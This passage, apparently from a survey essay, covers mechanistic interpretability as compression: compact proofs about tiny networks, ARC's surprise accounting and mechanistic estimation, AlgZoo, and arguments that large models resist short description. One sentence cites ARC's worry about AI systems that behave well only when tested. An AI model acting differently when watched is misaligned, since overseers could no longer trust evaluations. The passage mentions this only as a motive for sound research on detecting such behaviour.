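| The same, with a cheaper bound on the error | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call this correlation suggestive, but it is to be expected. A proof has to go through every table entry that it can't predict, and each one takes at least one operation, so their measure of understanding is close to a count of the proof's steps. 100 of the 102 strategies are also variants of the sub-cubic proof, so the correlation comes largely from the difference between this family and the two longer proofs. Within the family, the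 relationship is reversed in at least one case, where approximating the attention scores halves the number of unexplained dimensions but doubles the number of operations, to the nearest power of two.

The fall from 2³⁰ to 2¹³ is also less impressive than it sounds. The sub-cubic proof leaves 2¹³, or 8,192, numbers unexplained, which is about as many as the network's 8,320 weights, and the weights already describe its behavior completely. Most of the saving in operations comes from the cubic proof's argument about weighted averages, which applies to any network of this design, whatever it has learned. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that all but the shortest of their proofs contain little about what the network is doing. The shortest ones use the fact that larger numbers draw more attention. They also say that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

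The evidence about faithfulness is harder to dismiss, because it depends on a property of the networks and not just on the length of the proof. Some of the sub-cubic proofs approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, in which only a number's size matters. The 151 networks fit this pattern to different degrees, and the better the fit, the tighter the bound, even for proofs of the same length. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the fit accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound. This relationship is also partly built in, since the proof has to allow for whatever doesn't fit the pattern.

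Proof length alone can't measure understanding, because proving that a network is at least 0% accurate takes no work. Across all the strategies, the proofs that used more understanding, by the researchers' count, gave worse bounds. The researchers' explanation, that more compression usually loses more detail, is reasonable. But the method doesn't specify how to weigh operations against accuracy, so we can't use it to decide whether the cubic proof or the sub-cubic one shows more understanding.

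### Assuming the worst

In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace the parts of the network that an explanation ignores with zeros or averages. A proof has to allow for the most damaging values that those parts could take. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". If the proof ignores several parts, it has to assume that they all take their most damaging values at the same time.

The attention scores show how quickly this gets out of hand. The table of scores is the product of four matrices, and one pattern in it is about 600 times as strong as the next. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, they took out the main patterns and looked at what was left. The leftover part changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 for each step up in size, so the leftover part is too small to make the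 head prefer 40 to 41. But to find the figure of 1.85, one has to multiply the four leftover matrices together, and the proof was supposed to save that work. Cheaper methods give much larger bounds:

| How the proof bounds the leftover part | Bound | Equivalent steps in size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them and find the most that the product can stretch a list of numbers | 10.7 | 1.5 |
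| Find the most that each matrix can stretch a list, and multiply the results | 43 | 6 |
| Use the size of the entries in each matrix, and multiply the results | 2,732 | 390 |

The numbers only go up to 63, so with the last bound the proof can't even rule out that the head prefers 0 to 63. Each estimate is correct, since each matrix can stretch some list of numbers that much, but the list that one matrix stretches most is not the one that the next matrix stretches most. Showing this without multiplying would require some known structure in the leftover parts, which look like random noise. With more careful methods, Gross and colleagues got the bound down to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices. Other shortcuts failed completely. One guaranteed only that the network gets about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs right.

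This problem is likely to get worse in networks with more layers, where more errors combine. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of π. Nobody can prove that the digits are equally common, even though no known pattern would make one more common than another. ARC, which funded the work on proofs, considers guarantees unworkable for large networks and prefers estimates that are open to revision.

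### A layer that adds up rectangles

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layer, and MLP layers are especially hard to compress. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to write a short proof about the MLP layer in a network that adds numbers modulo 59. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the MLP layer in their own adding network, but not how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

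Yip and colleagues' network is a slightly different kind. It averages its two inputs before the MLP layer, which leaves it with the angle *w*(*a*+*b*)/2. The final scores depend on *w*(*a*+*b*), so the layer has to double the angle. Each neuron's incoming weights contain an angle φ of its own, and its outgoing weights contain an angle very close to 2φ. Yip and colleagues recognized the sum over the neurons for each frequency as an approximation to an integral:

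∫ max(0, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Apart from a scaling factor that is the same for all these neurons, the result is the score that Nanda and colleagues had found for each candidate answer *c*.

Yip and colleagues can check this account without trying every pair of inputs, because the widths of the rectangles and the steepest possible slope of the curve limit how far the sum can be from the integral. Across the network's four frequencies, this method guaranteed an error of at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size. The real error, which they found by trying every input, was only 3% to 5%. The guarantee is so much looser because it again assumes the worst case. The sum is too high where rectangles crowd together and too low where they are sparse, and these errors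 partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the account requires. For 82% of the frequencies in those networks, the actual errors were below 10%, and the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. The account therefore describes most of these networks well and shortens the check. But the bounds are loose and apply to one layer, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

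### Judging rival accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare accounts of the same networks. The networks took two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and had to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had studied such networks and disagreed about how they work. One held that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The other held that each neuron divides the reorderings into sets, called cosets, and treats all members of a set alike. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and proposed a third account that explains both teams' observations.

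To turn an explanation into a proof, they build an idealized network that follows it exactly. They calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead in the idealized network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. Under their own explanation, the idealized network treats all pairs of reorderings alike, so they only need to run it once. Nobody can cheat by writing "this network is 100% accurate" into the explanation, because the proof doesn't assume that anything in the explanation is true.

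Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks. The coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for all of them. Their own account guaranteed 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds to check, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. They found that many of the networks for which the proof failed did work differently. Some, for example, lacked neurons that the account requires. For the 55% of networks without such differences, the guarantee averaged 91.7%. That average is a little inflated, because they identified the differences by examining networks for which the proof had failed. But examining those failures also showed them gaps in their understanding, which is the best evidence that proofs are useful to researchers.

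A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against an account than a high guarantee is for one. In all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, the neurons do treat members of a coset alike, as the earlier team had observed, but the coset account leaves too many details open for their proof to work. There are no fixed rules for turning an account into a proof, and they admit they may have been too pessimistic in doing so. The earlier team's experiments on the network's parts had not settled the matter either. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not work as the coset account describes, the results pointed the same way as before.

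### Larger models

All these networks are tiny. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls compact proofs a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but notes that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models. Some recent work on larger networks proves more limited claims and doesn't use proof length to measure understanding. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in vision models with guarantees over whole regions of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can depart from language models such as GPT-2. Their bounds cover only one layer at a time, hold only near given inputs, and are looser in later layers.

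Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one dictionary for many layers at once. The researchers worked mainly with a language model of 33 million weights that writes simple stories. Their proof limits the error at each layer *l* by

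ε*ₗ* ≤ *Kₗ* ε*ₗ*₋₁ + *tₗ*,

where ε*ₗ*₋₁ is the limit for the layer before, *Kₗ* is the most that layer *l* can magnify a difference, and *tₗ* is the new error that the crosscoder introduces there. If *K* were 3 at every layer, four layers would magnify an early error 81 times.

The bound was useful within a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model. The error arises partly because several features often act on the same neuron, while the proof keeps only the strongest. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total effect on a neuron. The researchers raised this to 60% by penalizing overlaps during training, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the model's activations almost as well. They hope to reduce the remaining error by dividing it up differently or by grouping similar inputs, but expect this will generally make the proofs longer.

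## Scoring an explanation by how much surprise remains

ARC prefers heuristic explanations to proofs, which have to allow for the worst case in whatever they don't describe. As ARC researcher Jacob Hilton described it in 2024, a heuristic explanation gives a best guess based on the assumption that the network has no structure except what somebody has pointed out. If somebody later points out more structure, the guess changes.

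Interpretability researchers already reason this way. In one image classifier, a neuron that detects curves feeds another curve detector in a later layer, and researchers take the weights between them to explain why the later neuron responds to curves. To prove this, they would have to rule out a third neuron that responds to the same curves and cancels the signal. In practice, they assume no such neuron exists until someone finds one.

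Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried the approach on networks that output the largest of several numbers, the kind for which Gross and colleagues had written proofs. Wu's argument roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates are much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds are, partly because an estimate is allowed to be too high and a lower bound is not.

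### Surprise accounting

If anyone may revise a guess, there has to be some way to tell a good explanation from a lucky number. Hilton's method, surprise accounting, asks how surprising a network's behavior still is to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation measures how much it relies on coincidence. Relying on a fact that had an even chance of being false adds one bit. The surprise given the explanation is −log₂ of the probability that the behavior would occur by chance, given the information in the explanation. These two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Both are in bits, so we can add them without deciding how many operations a point of accuracy is worth.

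Hilton illustrates the method with a circuit that has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. All eight inputs go into both a top half and a bottom half. In each half, seven gates combine the eight values into four, then two, then one, and a final gate combines the results of the two halves. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate if at least one is. Some wires have a NOT, which flips the value. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, even though it looks random.

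| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE, so each adds one bit.

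Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds one bit to the explanation, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each TRUE carries only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415, bits of surprise, and all 256 carry 106.25 bits. This more than halves the total, but it is still far from a proof, since OR gates can output FALSE.

Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the NOTs on these pairs follow a pattern. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other seven, which include the two wires into the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs had an even chance of breaking the pattern, so noticing it adds 15 bits.

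Because of this pattern, the first gates in the two halves receive exactly opposite inputs. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, their outputs are also opposite, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". If both gates are of the same kind, the relationship disappears on average. Two ANDs with opposite inputs never both output TRUE and two ORs do so half the time, which averages to the one quarter expected from unrelated gates. Nobody has yet noticed which gates are which, so both cases are equally likely and the correlation halves at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125 at the final gate. That raises the chance of a TRUE from 75% to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or about 78.1%. Over 256 outputs this saves 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 bits that the pattern added.

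The last pattern is that every AND in the top half has an OR as its counterpart, and every OR an AND. There are seven such pairs, so this adds seven bits. The bottom half is then exactly the negation of the top half, so one of the final gate's inputs is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

Noticing the pattern of NOTs barely reduces the total surprise until one also notices the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Hilton suggested finding explanations automatically by starting with a generic explanation that has adjustable parameters and using gradient descent, the method that trains networks, to reduce the total surprise in small steps. Such a search could easily abandon a pattern that reduces the surprise only in combination with another.

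### When an explanation is complete

Hilton could be confident that nobody would find a much better explanation of this circuit, because he had built it. He chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. The top half took 21 random choices, 7 for the gates and 14 for the possible NOTs, and these fixed the corresponding 21 choices in the bottom half. Making the final gate an OR and treating its two wires alike fixed 2 more, for a total of 23 forced choices, the same as the total surprise.

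The general test is to compare an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. Picking one candidate out of 2ᵏ takes *k* bits of optimization. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the total surprise is much higher, the explanation is probably still missing some of the structure.

By this test, a lookup table can be a complete explanation. Suppose a network has memorized whether each of 1,000 strangers owns a dog, and the answers follow no pattern. With no explanation, the network's correct answers carry 1,000 bits of surprise. A table of the answers moves those bits into the explanation, leaving the total unchanged. But training also had to fix about 1,000 bits to store the answers, so no better explanation exists. If instead the dog owners all lived in odd-numbered houses and the network used this fact,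 an explanation that included it would have a far lower total, and the table would no longer be good enough. Surprise accounting rules out a lookup table only if a better explanation exists, whereas the methods for building dictionaries of a network's parts are meant to rule out lookup tables altogether.

The amount of optimization is hard to determine. Hilton could count his own choices, but nobody can do that for a trained network. The number of bits in its weights gives an upper limit, but it is usually far too high to be informative.

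### How this differs from minimum description length

Surprise accounting looks much like MDL, which also adds the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to specify whatever the rule doesn't determine. Hilton told readers who asked about the difference that MDL selects a model for some data, while surprise accounting judges explanations of a model we already have. If the data are the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, MDL would select a much simpler circuit that always outputs TRUE. If the circuit had to use the same kinds of gates, MDL would select "*x*₁ or not *x*₁". Both are excellent descriptions of the input–output function, but they don't explain why the circuit we were given computes that function.

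The two methods are closer if the data are the gates of the circuit itself. Describing the circuit choice by choice takes 45 bits: 21 for each half, one for the final gate and two for the possible NOTs on its wires. The patterns determine 23 of these choices, so only 22 bits are needed once the patterns are known. But stating the patterns adds 23 bits of surprise to the explanation, exactly as much as they save in describing the circuit. They are still worth noticing because they also account for 256 bits of behavior.

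All these figures depend on what else the circuit might have been, which Hilton calls the reference class. He assumed that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If there had been four equally likely kinds of gate, noticing the final OR would have added two bits instead of one, and the full explanation would have come to 31 bits instead of 23. Hilton concedes that his choice was somewhat arbitrary, and in 2024 he described this as an unresolved obstacle to making the method precise. The obstacle is bigger for a language model, because the alternatives to a given set of weights are much less clear.

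### Estimates that don't rely on samples

ARC has since made its definition of an explanation more specific. In *AlgZoo* (2026), an explanation of a network trained to have a low loss is a mechanistic estimate of that loss. "Mechanistic" means that one deduces the estimate from the network's structure, instead of running the network on some inputs and assuming that the others are similar.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strict this is. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests that its average output is 0, but the output is 1 for all 100 inputs tested out of a million possible ones. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator adds up the 100 known outputs, keeps the guess of 0 for all the others, and gets an average of 0.0001. ARC accepts this seemingly perverse estimate because it thinks that if the network really does always output 1, there must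 be a short explanation of why, and the estimator shouldn't get the right answer without it. ARC worries about AI systems that behave well whenever anyone tests them, so it doesn't want to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

ARC still uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network. For practical purposes, it judges an estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computation and aims to do better than random sampling. Sampling estimates averages well but is impractical for very rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in all.

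### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks meant as test cases for full understanding. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks with known right answers. A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was turning from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains a similar change by Anthropic's team mainly by the needs of current safety work. ARC thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

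ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time. After each number *x*, they update a short list of internal values *h* by the rule

*h*ₙₑᵥᵥ = max(0, *Ah* + *bx*),

where *A* and *b* are weights. After the last number, a final matrix turns *h* into a score for each position.

| Length of the list | Internal values | Weights | Accuracy | Does ARC understand it? |
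|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The difference between the smallest network's two scores has the form *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, with different positive coefficients in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that makes the answer right. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, and they are to within about one part in 2¹¹. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same, in a thin wedge that covers about one in 2π × 2¹¹, or 13,000, of all inputs. The measured error rate is very close to that. Estimating the error rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

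ARC then added up the surprise. The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in *A* was larger or smaller than 1, accounted for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four easy regions added 4 bits, and the near-equalities in the other two regions added 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains beyond that, because the calculation gives nearly the exact error rate.

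ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimization that training applied, since the coefficients probably had to be that close to equal for the network to work so well. This is reasonable but not an independent check, because nobody measured the amount of optimization, and ARC's guess relies on the same near-equality as its explanation.

The analysis also showed how to build a perfect version by hand. If every weight is 1 or −1, with the signs in the right places, the network subtracts one number from the other.

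Checking the regions one by one would not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The surprise from the checks would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid some of the checks, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC also built a version of this network by hand that is 99.99% accurate, but it is less sure that its understanding is complete.

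### The network with 432 weights

ARC understands parts of the largest of the three networks quite well. Two of its 16 internal values always add up to the largest number so far. At each step, the first becomes the sum of the two old values, and the second becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the list 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2).

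Three more values combine these two with the latest number. Two of them each hold the maximum of all the numbers except one, minus the latest number. These maximums are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number. With 22 internal values instead of 16, ARC could build a network by hand that calculates all ten such maximums and is 99% accurate.

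The trained network has only 16, and most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate out like this. ARC couldn't match them to the parts of its handmade network. It also couldn't work out how the small errors in its approximations add up, so it couldn't turn what it knew into an estimate of the network's accuracy. It published an open challenge to estimate the accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than sampling gives for the same amount of computation. The method has to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, to rule out a lucky guess.

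Readers of the post took up the challenge. One found that four of the internal values are closely approximated by a simple formula using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Keane noticed that replacing all but the two largest numbers with zeros makes the network 100% accurate. So its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers, and an estimate of its accuracy has to predict how often that interference changes the answer. Keane also worked out, for each pair of positions, which internal values are zero at each step. Once these are known, the rest of the computation is linear, so all its steps combine into a single matrix. These matrices behave quite differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

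This is progress on the mechanism, but Keane wasn't sure that it met ARC's terms, and neither reader's comments gave an estimate of accuracy to compare with sampling. ARC wants people to deduce a correlation between two internal values from the weights, not just observe it. Most accounts in interpretability research would fail that requirement because they rely on observing what a network does with examples.

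### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a good enough mechanistic estimate always exists. Its matching sampling principle holds that every type of network has an estimator, and every particular network has an explanation no longer than its weights (up to a constant factor), such that the estimator with that explanation does at least as well as sampling. Averaging the outputs for 1/ε² random inputs gives a squared error of about ε² times the variance of the outputs. In the same time, up to a constant factor, the estimator must achieve

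E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

Here M is the network, G is the estimator's answer, *x* is a random input and *c* is a random question about the network. Without *c*, the explanation could state the average output, and the estimator could copy it. A random question prevents this, because there are too many possible questions for the explanation to list all the answers.

Intuitively, choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs and outputs TRUE 49% of the time, although a simple analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would be enough to notice the difference. If the difference is too large to be an accident, something in the circuit must cause it. Perhaps different gates share the same inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations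 happen to give TRUE. Then the explanation only has to include which ten inputs matter, and the estimator can check all the combinations.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the conjecture implies one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. The conjecture is not quite a mathematical statement, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

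The principle also doesn't require people to understand the explanation. ARC expects many explanations to be as long and unreadable as the network, because an algorithm will use them. *AlgZoo* describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". But in the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presented the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

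ARC has suggested that an explanation might contain a compressed description of the network's weights. Suppose an estimator works for networks with random weights. A trained network's weights aren't random, but they might be typical of some more structured family. A description of that family would be such a compressed description, much like Koppel's sophistication. The estimator could then treat whatever the description doesn't specify as random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) repeats this idea but adds that it probably doesn't work exactly as stated.

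### What ARC has achieved so far

The main result, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, is for untrained networks with random weights and *n* neurons in each layer. Their algorithm calculates the means, variances and covariances of the first layer's values from the weights, without running the network on any inputs. It then uses these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and so on to the output. More accurate versions also track relationships among three or four neurons at a time.

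They proved that for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, this takes about *n*/ε² operations, while sampling takes *n*²/ε². The proof covers a somewhat simplified kind of network. In experiments on ordinary networks with 256 neurons per layer, their best algorithms were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms were often slower in running time because nobody had optimized the code.

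The algorithm's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. At such low probabilities, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero.

ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so updating the estimate at each step of training would produce an estimate for the trained network. Nobody has shown how to do that update. Random networks are also the easiest case for a method that assumes there is no structure until someone points it out, because they have hardly any. Training can make complicated relationships among many neurons important, and the current algorithm would miss them.

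Even random networks are still a problem when they have many layers. In June 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve its estimates, starting with eight hidden layers. jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* describes a later round with 32. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC expects the winning approach to avoid sampling. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the ultimate goal is to find methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

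Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that everything a network does very likely has a good explanation. He puts the chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well know within 6 to 12 months.

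## How much an intelligible account must leave out

ARC can accept explanations that are as long as the network itself because it plans to give them to an algorithm. A person needs a much shorter explanation, which for most networks has to leave something out. How much depends on the network and on how many bits the reader can take in.

### The rate–distortion curve

Take all the descriptions of a network that are at most *L* bits long, and find the one with the smallest error:

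D(L) = min { error(d) : length(d) ≤ L }.

Plotting this error against *L* gives the rate–distortion curve. The name comes from Claude Shannon's theory of lossy codes, in which the rate is the number of bits sent and the distortion is the error. The curve never rises, because a higher limit on bits still allows the shorter description. The compression proposal depends on how much error remains when the description is short enough for people to take in.

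For the imaginary adding network with 100 mistakes, the curve falls almost at once. Without a description, someone who guesses the same answer every time is wrong about 99% of the time. The 200-bit rule "add, then take the remainder" cuts the error to 0.8%, and removing the rest takes another 1,530 bits.

At the other extreme, imagine a network that has memorized a million yes-or-no facts with no pattern to them. Shannon's theory gives the exact curve for this case. A description that gets a fraction *e* of the facts wrong needs at least

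1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits per fact. Getting 90% of them right takes 531,000 bits, about half the length of the full list. A page of 3,000 characters holds 24,000 bits, and no description of that length can get more than about 59% right, when pure guessing gets 50%. Reaching 59% would also take a code that nobody could read. Someone who used the page to list 24,000 of the answers and guessed the rest would get only 51.2% right.

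### The incompressibility argument

Lillicrap and Kording think that a network with human-like abilities is more like the list of facts than like the adding network. Their argument has three premises:

1. People need a compact description to understand a system in any meaningful way.
2. Doing as well as people do in a complicated world takes a great many facts that do not compress.
3. Much shorter versions of a system that relies on such facts perform badly.

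If all three are true, no description of such a network can be both compact enough to understand and good enough to do the network's job.

Lillicrap and Kording base the premise about compactness on experience. They say it has held "at least so far" and allow that other intelligent beings might not need compactness. They illustrate the premise about facts with balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Nobody could work these facts out from a general principle. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. At 100 characters per category, that knowledge would fill seven or eight novels, and Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the true figure could be megabytes per category. They expect short models to work where the world is simple, as such models do for the reflex that keeps our eyes steady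 when we turn our heads.

Lillicrap and Kording support the premise about performance by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules can never be beaten. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go that well, and centuries of instruction books have largely failed to provide one. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this partly to the number of possible Go games, which they put at around 10¹⁶⁰⁰ even counting only reasonably likely ones. A piece of knowledge that rules out half of them leaves practically as many as before.

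The number of games can't be the whole reason. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With large enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go, yet one rule is enough to play it perfectly: write the heap sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leave an even number of 1s in every column. Lillicrap and Kording's other reason is better. They describe the rules for playing Go well as heavy-tailed, meaning that after someone learns any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to improve.

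### Short and long tails

Suppose that skill at some game depends on a million rules, and that the *k*-th most important rule matters in proportion to 1/*k*. In another game, each rule covers half of whatever the earlier rules left uncovered. Someone who learns the most important rules first would make very different progress in the two games:

| Rules learned | Covered, if the *k*-th rule matters in proportion to 1/*k* | Covered, if each rule covers half of what remains |
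|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 87.5% |
| 7 | 18% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 36% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 68% | nearly 100% |
| 237,000 | 90% | nearly 100% |

In the game with the long tail, learning ten times as many rules adds only about 16 percentage points. Choosing different rules wouldn't help, because these are already the most important ones. The numbers are invented, since nobody has counted the rules of Go, but they show how a network could have plenty of simple structure and still have no short description that covers most of what it does.

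A player who knows 68% of what matters would probably lose every game to one who knows 90%. Still, a book that accounted for two thirds of a Go network's moves would be a great advance on what anyone has now, even if a program based on it played badly. So the argument rules out a short description that plays as well as the network, but leaves open whether one could be accurate enough for some other purpose.

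### Terabytes and kilobytes

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott apply a similar argument to today's language models. They write that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that people can grasp, ideally using only short-term memory. They think it unlikely that anyone could explain such a model in under a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, the model might have been needlessly complicated.

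That was true of the adding network, whose 7.3 million bits of weights do the job of a one-line program. On harder tasks, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

The argument doesn't depend on the exact limit. A kilobyte seems too strict, since medical students learn from thousand-page textbooks, about 3 megabytes of text each, without being expected to hold a whole book in short-term memory. But even 3 megabytes is less than 1/300,000 of a terabyte.

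Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record as evidence. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. Those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, however, Potts (2025) writes that the number of success stories is rising fast.

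As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from large-scale patterns of activity, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of tracking every molecule. They report using such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. Their description is also short and lossy, but it starts from a different level. *The limited upside of interpretability* is pessimistic for a related reason, which concerns time instead of the length of the description. It argues that running a complex agent in its real environment may be the most efficient way to find out what it will do. Coarser models might still make reliable predictions, but only about some things.

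### Listing the facts and explaining the lookup

One reply is to give up on compressing the facts and explain only how the network uses them, just as we can understand how a phone book works without knowing the numbers in it. In a two-part code, the account of how the network looks up facts would be the rule, and the facts themselves would be the residual.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuit Tracing* that when Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some of its features promote answers of roughly the right size. Others work like entries in an addition table for last digits. One of them is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the rough size and the last digit give 95. The table needs at most 100 entries, and a sentence or two is enough to explain how the model uses it.

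Even here, labeling the entries was hard. The researchers at first thought the feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5, based on the texts that activated it. They could correct this because they could check all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features that represent, say, dozens of slightly different kinds of refusal.

This reply is less convincing when the facts interact. A phone number doesn't depend on the other entries in the phone book, but the value of a shape on a Go board depends on the stones around it. Sometimes the reader also needs the facts themselves. A doctor who wants to know whether a model has learned the wrong dose for a drug needs to see the dose it learned, and an account of how the model looks up doses won't help.

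### Networks trained to have small circuits

Another reply is to explain one behavior at a time. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made this easier by training language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to follow.

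The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with a loss of at most 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity.

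On average, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits of the same accuracy in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit that closes strings has only nine connections between 12 parts. One neuron detects the quotation mark that opens a string, and another detects its type. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find that mark and the second's to copy its type. Removing these parts from the network severely damaged its performance on the task.

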